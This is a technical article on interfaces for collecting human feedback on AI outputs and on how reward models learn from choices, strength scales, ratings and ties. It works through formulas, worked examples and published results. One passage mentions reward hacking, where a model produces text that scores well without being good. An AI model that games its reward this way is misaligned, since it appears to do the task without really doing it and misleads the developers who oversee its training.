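# Feedback interfaces for labelling AI model outputs: graded comparisons, thumbs up and down, and separate scores for helpfulness and harm

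## What a labelling interface records and what a reward model learns from it

A labelling interface is a screen on which a person judges text written by an AI model. It shows a prompt (the question or instruction given to the model), one or more responses, and a fixed set of options for judging them, such as two buttons, a row of steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a scale from 1 to 5, or a thumb up and a thumb down. Developers use these judgements to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

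Developers collect human judgements because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most questions. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't judge whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactless. People can, and they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. But people are slow, and training involves scoring many responses, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human judgements. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is then used in place of a person's judgement.

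In an invented example, a user with high blood pressure writes that they feel fine and asks whether they can stop taking their tablets. Response A warmly agrees, saying that feeling well is a good sign and that the user knows their own body best. Response B, which is accurate but less welcome, explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, that the user may feel fine because the tablets are working, and that they should talk to the prescriber before changing anything.

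### From a click to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the full training process for InstructGPT, an OpenAI system released before ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of the system, and the contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise choices, each a judgement of which of two responses is better, so four responses yield six choices and nine yield 36. The training set for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts.

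The reward model began as a language model, whose final layer converts its internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and had the network output one number instead. In the common construction, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, the number comes from the network's state at the end of the response, so it can depend on the whole text. Training adjusts the network until the responses that people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they did not choose. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking share responses and are far from independent. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

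The finished reward model then trains the language model. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues did not use the raw score alone. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the core of what they maximised was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

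where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the probability that the same model gave to it before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It is there because the score is only a prediction of what people would like. A language model under enough pressure to score highly can end up producing text that scores well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

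A simpler use of the scores is rejection sampling. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the model on them. The developer can also skip the training and use the scores to pick which of several responses to show.

Developers repeat both uses. They collect judgements on the current model's responses, train on them, and then collect more on the improved model's responses. Lambert counts 14 such stages in the data collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Since InstructGPT, many teams have also started using AI models to do some or all of the labelling, and nobody outside the leading companies knows the mix of human and AI judgements behind their latest models. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. The judgements that an interface lets people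 express still limit what any of these methods can learn from human labels.

### Four design choices

A designer first has to decide how many responses the person judges at once. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a judgement of one response "lacks any grounding". The person has to rely on their own standard and apply it consistently across responses. In a comparison, the other response serves as the standard, but only for that pair. Ranking a longer list, as labellers did for InstructGPT, gives more information per screen but takes more effort.

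Answers also range from coarse to graded. At the coarsest, the research institute Ai2 puts a thumb up and a thumb down under responses in its public demos. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-step scale between two responses in its early work. An even number of steps has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favour one response, which makes it a forced choice. Arena, a public site for comparing models, offers a tie. Much of the gradation never reaches the reward model because, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone reduces a graded comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, although some training methods use the strength of the preference.

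Interfaces also differ in how many qualities, or axes, the person scores. Someone giving a single overall verdict has to weigh accuracy against tone and length, while an interface with several axes asks for a separate score on each. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA project, collected both kinds of judgement in one sitting. Annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then compared the pair on a six-step scale, with an extra option for cases where neither response was valid. Each task therefore produced up to ten ratings and a comparison. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they also collected an overall mark from 1 to 7 and eleven separate yes-or-no flags, including ones for made-up facts, violent content and harmful advice.

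The last choice is who gives the feedback. An annotator is paid to judge responses under written guidelines, usually responses to somebody else's prompt. A user reacts to a response they asked for, without guidelines, and can usually choose not to react. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had not written the prompts and might misread what the customer had wanted. A user knows what they wanted but may be unable to tell whether the answer is true. Either annotators or users can be shown one response or two. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown users two responses and let them pick one.

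The main kinds of interface might produce the records below for the blood-pressure question. The answers are invented, and another person could well give different ones.

| Interface | What the person sees | What the interface records |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice, by an annotator | A and B together | B is better |
| Strength scale, by an annotator | A and B together | B is much better |
| Absolute rating from 1 to 5, by an annotator | One response at a time | A: 2; B: 4 |
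| Binary vote, by the user | Only the response the chatbot gave | Thumb up if it was A; thumb down, or nothing, if it was B |
| Several axes from 1 to 5, by an annotator | One response at a time | A: correctness 1, coherence 5; B: correctness 5, coherence 5 |
| Helpfulness score with a separate harm label, by an annotator | One response at a time | A: helpfulness 3, harmful; B: helpfulness 4, not harmful |

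The pairwise record would be the same if response A had been sound advice with a clumsy opening sentence. With binary votes, one user sees A and another sees B, so anyone comparing the two responses has to do it afterwards, using votes from different people.

### How choices become scores

A record such as "B is better" contains no number, yet the reward model has to output one. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength $p$ and set the probability that B beats A at $p_B/(p_A+p_B)$. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so reward modelling writes each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_B}$ then gives

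$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores appears in the result. With a gap of 0 each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Put as odds, every extra point multiplies them by about 2.7.

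Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the recorded choices, which is the loss. For a pair in which people chose one response and rejected the other, it is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5, perhaps because friendly answers won most of the earlier comparisons. An annotator then chooses B. These scores gave B a 27% chance of being chosen, so the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to score B higher and A lower. By the time B leads by 2 points, the loss has fallen to 0.13 and the pair has little further influence on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this process as logistic regression on differences in reward.

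The size of the score gap depends on how often annotators choose each response. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose B, the total loss is lowest when B's score is about 1 point higher than A's. If all 100 choose B, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Most pairs get only a handful of labels, often just one, so the reward model has to learn the strength of a preference by generalising across similar pairs.

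Because only the gap between scores matters, adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Scores of −1 for A and 1 for B fit the annotator's choice exactly as well as 99 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the probabilities. The choices can therefore show that B is better than A, but not whether both are excellent or both are dreadful. Lambert likewise notes that the "chosen" response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If A had been paired with a response C that told the user to double the dose, the annotator would have chosen A, and A would have entered the training set as the good example.

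Ouyang and colleagues set the undetermined constant by shifting all the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero. This fixes the overall average but not the level for each prompt. That does little harm during reinforcement learning, which compares responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all their scores favours none of them. It is a problem for a cut-off, such as withholding any response that scores below zero, because when a reward model is trained only on choices, zero is not guaranteed to mean the same thing for a medical question as for a poem.

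The formula also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A), a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and choices are independent of one another and of who is judging. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the probability normally refers to the choice of an annotator drawn at random from a population. A probability of 73% for response B could then mean that nearly everyone leans mildly towards it, or that about three-quarters of annotators firmly put accuracy first and the rest just as firmly prefer warmth. The recorded choices and the score gap look alike in both cases.

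How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues that a reward model mainly needs to rank responses correctly and does not need accurate probabilities. That seems right for picking the best of several responses. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty is more demanding, because the size of the score gap determines how far training moves the language model toward the higher-scoring response.

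### Ratings and yes-or-no labels

Judgements of a single response need a different loss. When an annotator has given a response a rating $s$, the usual method is regression, which penalises the squared distance between the score and the rating:

$$L = (r - s)^2$$

When the label is a yes or a no, with $z=1$ for a thumb up and $z=0$ for a thumb down, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[z \log \sigma(r) + (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(r))\right]$$

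Here $\sigma(r)$ is the predicted probability of a thumbs up for that one response. If the reward model predicts a 60% chance of a thumbs up for response A, the loss is 0.51 if the user votes it up and 0.92 if the user votes it down.

With either loss, adding a constant to every score changes the loss. If the annotator rated response A at 2 and the reward model scores it at 2, adding 1 to all the model's scores raises the loss on that response from 0 to 1. The absolute level of the scores therefore depends on the labels, and on what the annotators meant by a 2 or a thumbs up. Regression also extends easily to scoring several qualities at once. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their reward model to output five numbers, one for each quality their annotators had rated.

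### Measuring agreement between annotators

All of these losses treat the label as the thing to predict, so it matters how far two people would give the same one. Counting the share of identical answers flatters the annotators, because two people who answered at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs. Both choose the left-hand response in 40 pairs and both choose the right-hand one in 30, so they agree on 70%. The first annotator chose left 60 times in all and the second 50 times. Had they handed out answers at those rates without reading anything, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A value of 1 means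 perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement makes the most difference when one answer is rare, as is often the case with harm labels. If two annotators each flag 5 out of 100 responses as harmful and never flag the same one, they still agree on 90% of the responses. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was 50%. The reward models were about as accurate as another labeller would have been, predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time.

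Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded scales and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues used a version with squared weights for their six-step comparisons and got 0.489 on the raw answers. They then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair, dropped the pairs on which even those three differed widely, and got 0.843. When they also excluded pairs whose answers averaged out to no preference, the figure rose to 0.878. The two higher figures apply only to the labels that were kept, and they are weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed, because the filtering removed disagreement by design. The filtering may well have produced cleaner training data, but it also meant that the reward model was trained on few of the pairs that really divided people, so its scores for new pairs of that kind are extrapolations.

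## Choosing between two responses and saying by how much

With a strength scale, an annotator records which of two responses is better and by how much. In Lambert's five-step example, the options range from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and the interface stores them as the numbers 1 to 5. Researchers often call this a pairwise Likert scale. It is easily confused with an ordinary Likert rating, where the annotator scores one response from 1 to 5, because both are stored as a single whole number. An ordinary rating of 4 means that the response is good, while a 4 on the strength scale means that B is somewhat better than A, whether both are excellent or both are poor. If the two responses swapped places on the screen, that 4 would become a 2.

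*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts that used both kinds of scale. Labellers compared pairs of summaries on a nine-point scale to produce training data, and in a separate task they rated single summaries from 1 to 7. The written rubric for the rating task defined an overall quality of 1 as a terrible summary, 4 as an okay one that could be much improved, and 7 as an excellent one. Definitions like these are harder to write for a strength scale, because "much better" has to cover both a correct sum compared with a wrong one and a lively poem compared with a dull one.

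### What the steps measure

Labellers used OpenAI's nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Confidence and size of difference usually go together, but not always. A labeller can be certain that B is better when the two responses are identical except for a spelling mistake in A. The same labeller may know that one of two long medical answers contains a dangerous error but be unable to tell which, so the difference is large but their confidence is low.

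According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, had to choose one of two responses, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". With two possible winners and four levels, the interface could record eight different answers. The lowest level covers both annotators who see a trivial difference and those who can't decide. To make the responses differ, Meta drew them from two versions of the model and varied the randomness used to generate them.

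Meta used a different scale to compare its finished models with competitors, with seven steps and "about the same" in the middle. It therefore forced a choice when collecting training data but allowed ties when measuring results. This makes sense because the standard reward-model loss needs a winner for every pair, whereas an evaluation can report how many comparisons were ties.

### What a bare choice leaves out

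Most developers reduce a graded comparison to a chosen and a rejected response before training. "B is much better" and "B is slightly better" then become the same record. If the reward model gives both pairs the same score gap, training changes both gaps by the same amount.

If annotators only choose a side, the reward model has to infer the strength of their preference from how often people choose each side across similar pairs, which is an inefficient way to learn something the annotator already knew. A strength scale also distinguishes mild leanings from a firm split, which can produce the same share of choices for B. Mild leanings put ratings near the middle of the scale, while a firm split puts them at the ends.

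Discarding weak preferences is no better, at least in OpenAI's summarisation project. The researchers found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but leaving out the low-confidence labels still made it worse. So the strength of a label indicates how much the model should learn from it, and there are several ways to build that into the loss.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

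Write $g$ for the current score gap, $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$. For a bare choice the loss is $-\log \sigma(g)$. The useful quantity here is the push, meaning how fast the loss falls as the gap widens:

$$-\frac{dL}{dg} = 1 - \sigma(g) = \sigma(-g)$$

This is the probability that the reward model assigns to the response the annotator rejected. It is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the model becomes confident in the correct ranking.

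Meta subtracted a margin $m$ inside the sigmoid, with a larger margin for stronger preferences:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(g - m), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(m - g)$$

Wang and colleagues instead moved the same number outside, as a weight:

$$L_{\text{weight}} = -m \log \sigma(g), \qquad \text{push} = m\,\sigma(-g)$$

Both teams tried $m = 3$ for their strongest preference. At a score gap of 1, the two losses behave almost identically, with a push of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ from the margin and $3 \times 0.27 = 0.81$ from the weight. At a gap of 4, the margin still gives $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, while the weight gives only $3 \times 0.018 = 0.05$. Training with the margin therefore keeps widening a gap of 4 as strongly as training without one would widen a gap of 1, while training with the weight barely widens it further.

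Another method, soft labels, sets a target probability for each level of preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest preference to the weakest. For a target $p$, the loss is $-p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-g)$, which makes the push $p - \sigma(g)$. The push is zero when the model's probability equals the target, which for a target of 0.95 happens at a gap of about 2.9. If the gap is wider than that, training narrows it.

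| Loss for the strongest preference | Push at a gap of −1 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Weight of 3 | 2.19 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

The margin and the weight also differ when the reward model prefers the wrong response, as in the column for a gap of −1. The push from a margin can never exceed 1, however badly the model has misjudged the pair. A weight of 3 can push up to three times as hard, so most of its effect falls on strong preferences that the model still gets wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the weight as equivalent to showing the model the same pair several times.

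That comparison also explains why the weight preserves the link between scores and probabilities but the margin breaks it. Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair, 73 choose B, and all 100 call their choice much better. Counting each answer three times does not change the proportions, so the weighted loss is still lowest at a gap of about 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator prefers B. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.5, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a 97% chance.

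When annotators' preferences differ in strength, the weighted loss gives stronger preferences more influence. If 70 annotators find A slightly better, with a weight of 1 each, and 30 find B much better, with a weight of 3 each, B has a total weight of 90 against A's 70 and ends up with the higher score. A developer would welcome that result if the 30 had noticed a dangerous error, but it is harder to defend if they just say "much better" more readily than the others.

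### How well the strengths worked for Llama 2

Meta reported in 2023 how often its reward models picked the same response as the annotator at each strength of preference. On test pairs about helpfulness, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" ones, 60.9% of the "slightly better" ones and 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" ones. The safety reward model's agreement fell from 94.3% to 55.3% across the same levels on its own test pairs. The overall accuracy of the two models, 63.2% and 64.5%, therefore averages over clear cases, which they handled well, and close cases, on which they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

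Some of the decline is presumably due to the labels. When two responses are nearly equal, annotators choose by personal taste, and Meta found that human agreement also fell on similar pairs. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the language model. But over 14 weekly batches and about 1.4 million comparisons, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" answers rose steeply and the share of "significantly better" answers fell, which Meta attributed to the model's improvement. If the pattern has held for the far stronger models of 2026, a growing share of new comparison data consists of the pairs whose winner is hardest to predict.

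Meta also tested the margin by training the helpfulness reward model with no margin, small margins and large margins. From the strongest level to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
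| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain looks real but is small. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point overall, and by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs with the large margin. The margin also pushed the scores towards two separate clusters, one high and one low, which accuracy figures do not capture. The larger margin had a stronger effect, which fits the arithmetic above, since a margin of 3 keeps widening gaps that are already wide. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and called for more work on calibrating the scores. A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses could ignore the clusters, because picking depends only on the order of the scores.

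Later experiments have not settled whether the margin or the weight is better. In 2024, Wang and colleagues got better results with the weight. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with each method, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, and tested them on two benchmarks. The margin did better in five of the twelve combinations and the weight in seven.

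It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on human strength labels. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) set the margin for each pair from the reward model's confidence, without strength labels, and reported better accuracy and better results on later tasks. This saves annotation effort, but a margin computed that way can only amplify differences already present in the model's scores. A human label can correct a model that gives similar scores to two responses when one of them is dangerous.

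### Letting the data place the steps

Margins, weights and soft labels all depend on numbers that somebody has to invent. Nothing in the annotators' answers shows that "significantly better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues also object that none of these losses comes from a description of how people use the scale. The margin is a clear example, because with $m = 3$ and equal scores, the formula gives each response a 5% chance of winning and leaves the remaining 90% unassigned.

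Their alternative is ordinal regression, a statistical method for answers that have an order but no fixed spacing. It treats the annotator as perceiving the difference between two responses with some random error and then reporting which interval the perceived difference falls into. The boundaries between the intervals are thresholds, and training learns them along with the scores. If $s = r_B - r_A$ and $t_k$ is the lower boundary of level $k$, then

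$$P(\text{answer at level } k \text{ or higher}) = \sigma(s - t_k)$$

and the probability of one particular level is the difference between two neighbouring values.

Suppose the score-gap thresholds for B being slightly better, better and much better are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with the same values negated for A. If B scores 1 point higher than A, the model predicts "B much better" 12% of the time, "B better" 26%, "B slightly better" 24%, "about the same" 20%, and some degree of preference for A in the remaining 18%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's answer. For "B much better", this is $-\log\sigma(s - 3)$, where $s$ is B's score minus A's, which is exactly Meta's margin loss with a learned threshold as the margin. For the lower levels, unlike the margin loss, it also penalises a gap that is too wide, so an answer of "slightly better" counts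 as evidence that B is not much better.

When the thresholds are learned, training could inflate the scores and thresholds without limit, because if every training pair falls in the correct interval, multiplying them all by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds. They also tried giving A and B independent thresholds in case annotators use the two halves of the scale differently. The mirror-image version has fewer parameters but did better in ten of the twelve combinations.

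The mirror-image version had a higher average score than all the hand-set methods in seven of the twelve combinations. A margin, a weight or a soft label beat it in the other five. Afsharrad and colleagues report gains of 2 to 5% on average, but the improvement looks modest given this split. The method also usefully removes the need to choose the numbers by hand.

A separate comparison with plain Bradley–Terry training gave a more striking result. Errors fell from 433 to 282 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The average score gap on those errors also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as a sign that the remaining mistakes are close calls. But part of that drop may reflect a change of scale, because the penalty on the thresholds also tends to hold the scores down, and a point need not mean the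 same thing in the two models.

The learned thresholds can also predict how strongly people will prefer one response. On 448 test pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact level only 29.7% of the time, but came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best alternative, fitting thresholds afterwards to a reward model trained with a margin, scored 16.1% and 48.7%. Wang and colleagues' figures for the full dataset imply that answering "about the same" every time would come within one level on about 55% of pairs, which is clearly worse than the ordinal model but better than any of the methods that fit thresholds afterwards.

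Some work uses "ordinal" to describe the scores instead of the feedback. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. Training needs only to know which response was chosen, but it can also use labels of good, normal or bad for individual responses. A response on which people disagree can get high probabilities for both a low and a high rating, which a single score cannot represent. The method raised accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4% over earlier reward models on several benchmarks. Adding the quality labels changed average accuracy by a point or less, which suggests that most of the gain came from the form of the score.

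### Should the scale have a middle?

Wang and colleagues left a tie off their scale to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look more closely at small differences. This reasoning is plausible, since an annotator paid by the task may choose a tie to avoid reading two long answers. But Wang and colleagues did not test their interface against one with a tie option.

The argument against forced choice is that some pairs are equally good, and making annotators choose between them adds noise to the labels. Suppose the reward model has a gap of 1 between two responses that an annotator finds equally good, and the annotator picks one at random. Half the time the annotator picks the response the reward model scores higher, and the bare-choice loss widens the gap with a push of 0.27. The other half of the time, it narrows the gap with a push of 0.73. The average is a push of 0.23 towards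 narrowing the gap, so random picks do train the model to score the responses equally, but slowly and through contradictory labels.

Forced choice works only if people break ties at random. If they settle doubtful cases by picking the longer response or the one they read last, the labels will show a consistent preference for length or position, and collecting more data will not remove it. Wang and colleagues found a slight lean towards the second response, concentrated among the "slightly better" answers, though they could not rule out that the second responses were better. They also had several annotators judge each pair. In 22% of pairs the answers averaged out to no preference, but a project that collected one label per pair would have recorded a winner for each of these.

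Ties are common when the interface allows them. In Meta's seven-point evaluation, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with the ChatGPT of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Under forced choice, nearly a third of the results would have depended on how people break ties. Meta's "negligibly better / unsure" level is a compromise. The annotator must still name a winner but marks the choice as doubtful, so a developer can decide later how much weight to give it. Meta kept these pairs and set their margin to zero, which treats them as ordinary wins with no required gap.

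### Modelling a tie

Statisticians had extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties long before anyone trained a chatbot. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares the two best-known versions. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published theirs in 1967. It adds a threshold $\alpha$ that a perceived difference must exceed before anyone names a winner:

$$P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(s - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(-s - \alpha)$$

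A tie takes whatever probability is left. This is the ordinal model above with only three answers. Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, that is, to the square root of their product. With a constant $\nu$ that sets how common ties are,

$$P(\text{B wins}) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}$$

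and the tie has the third term of the denominator as its numerator. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when $\alpha$ or $\nu$ is zero.

If the constants are set so that equally good responses tie a third of the time ($\alpha = 0.69$ and $\nu = 1$), a score gap of 2 in favour of B leads to these predictions:

| Model | B wins | Tie | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 88% | no such answer | 12% |
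| Rao–Kupper | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Davidson | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The choice between Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model matters to a developer who plans to delete the ties and train on the rest. In Davidson's model, B wins 7.4 times as often as A, the same ratio as in Bradley–Terry, so deleting ties loses information but leaves the score gap correct. In the Rao–Kupper model, B wins 12.4 times as often, because people tie more often on pairs where the weaker response would have had a chance. A reward model trained only on the decisive answers would then put the gap at about 2.5 instead of 2. Which model fits annotators better is an empirical question. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses how this kind of mismatch distorts measured preference strength and proposes a correction, but no human comparisons with recorded ties were available for its experiments.

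A tie label also gives the reward model a more direct training signal than a random forced choice. For the pair with a gap of 1, each "tie" answer narrows the gap with a push of 0.42 under the Rao–Kupper loss. Random forced choices narrow it with an average push of 0.23, because some of them widen the gap.

Most tests of this idea have built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model. *TODO* (2024) extended DPO to handle ties as well as wins and losses, and reported consistently better results than plain DPO. It left reward-model training to future work. The mathematics of ties is well developed, but there is still little evidence that a tie button improves a reward model trained on human labels.

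### What a tie means on Arena

Arena sends a user's prompt to two anonymous models and lets the user vote for either response or call a draw. The site uses the votes to rate the models, much as chess federations rate players, so a draw usually pulls two models' ratings together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) argues that this is a mistake. If a prompt is very easy, a strong and a weak model will both get it right, and if it has one objective answer, both may give the same one. Across three datasets, the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompt predicted draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings did. Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved four rating systems' predictions of later votes by a relative 1 to 3%, even though those votes still included draws.

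This finding is a reason not to use ties to rank models, but a much weaker reason not to use them to train a reward model. If two models both name the right capital city, their responses are equally good, even if one model would do better on a harder prompt. A reward model scores responses, so it should learn from that tie. The finding also suggests that ties often result from easy prompts, so a developer who sees many ties might do better to use harder prompts than to change the rating buttons.

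Arena also has a "both are bad" button, which lets voters record that even the better response wasn't good enough, something they can't show by choosing between the two. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) interprets a "both are bad" vote as meaning that the voter judged both answers to be below their own threshold. Of the votes it analysed, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so under two-thirds had a winner. A single "no preference" button would have combined these two groups, which are nearly equal in size but have opposite implications for whether the models are fit for use.

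A developer could train a reward model on these votes by counting each one as a thumbs down for both responses and applying the yes-or-no loss for single responses. That would give the scores a zero point. Wang and colleagues had their own option for two invalid responses, and they took the simpler approach of excluding those answers from the data.

However, the zero point might shift over time. The share of "both are bad" votes has risen, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests whether changes in the prompts, the models and the interface account for the rise. It attributes the remainder to voters becoming harder to please. This inference works by elimination, so any change the researchers didn't measure would also look like rising standards. Still, people judge a chatbot against what they have come to expect from chatbots, so the same response may pass in one year and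 fail in another.

### Does "much better" mean the same to two people?

On average, stronger labels mark clearer differences. Meta's reward models were more accurate at each step up the scale, and its annotators agreed more often on pairs with larger differences. Neither finding shows that individual annotators mean the same size of difference by the same label. Two people could both perceive a gap of 2 between a pair of responses, but if one says "much better" for any gap above 1 and the other only for gaps above 3, they will choose different labels. With Meta's large margins, the first person's label produces a margin of 3 and the second's a margin of 2 or less.

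To deal with this problem, OpenAI's summarisation researchers labelled some of the comparisons themselves. They then worked out, for each labeller, how high on the nine-point scale an answer had to be before they could expect to agree with it 80% of the time. When they chose between reward models, they counted only answers above that labeller's threshold as high-confidence. Their use of separate thresholds suggests that they did not trust the same number to mean the same thing from everyone.

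Agreement statistics are less informative here than they seem, because they combine disagreement about which response is better with disagreement about how to word the difference. In Meta's seven-point evaluation, three people judged each pair. Their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance as kappa does, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were closely matched. Wang and colleagues' weighted kappa of 0.489 on raw answers falls within that range, though the two statistics are not directly comparable. Disagreement about which response is better is considerable on its own. When choosing between summaries, OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and its researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

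Afsharrad and colleagues tested this indirectly by moving labels by one level, to imitate miscalibrated annotators, and retraining the ordinal model. Even with every label moved, its RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. They credit the learned thresholds, which can shift along with the labels. Another possible explanation is that RewardBench only checks which response scores higher, so the exact level matters little. In either case, the model learned one set of thresholds for all annotators, so the test does not cover a dataset where one annotator's "better" is another's "much better".

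These differences affect the weighted loss most, because an annotator who always uses the strongest label has three times the influence of one who always uses the weakest. Correcting for them requires annotators to label some of the same pairs. OpenAI gave most comparisons to a single labeller, but took 10 to 20% of each person's work from a shared pool, which let it compare labellers on identical pairs. In most batches it also repeated one standard comparison, between summaries from an early model and summaries written by people, and found that the labellers' preference stayed roughly constant. A similar check would have helped Meta interpret the growing share of "negligibly better / unsure" answers for Llama 2, which could have come from better responses, as Meta believed, or partly from annotators who had become less willing to use the stronger labels.

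## Rating one response at a time, and why ratings and choices disagree

Two annotators who mean different things by "much better" can still agree on which response is better. With an absolute rating, the label is only a number, so they have no separate choice to agree on. If one annotator gives a 4 to any response without errors and the other saves 4s for exceptional work, they may give the same response a 4 and a 3, and the reward model has to fit both.

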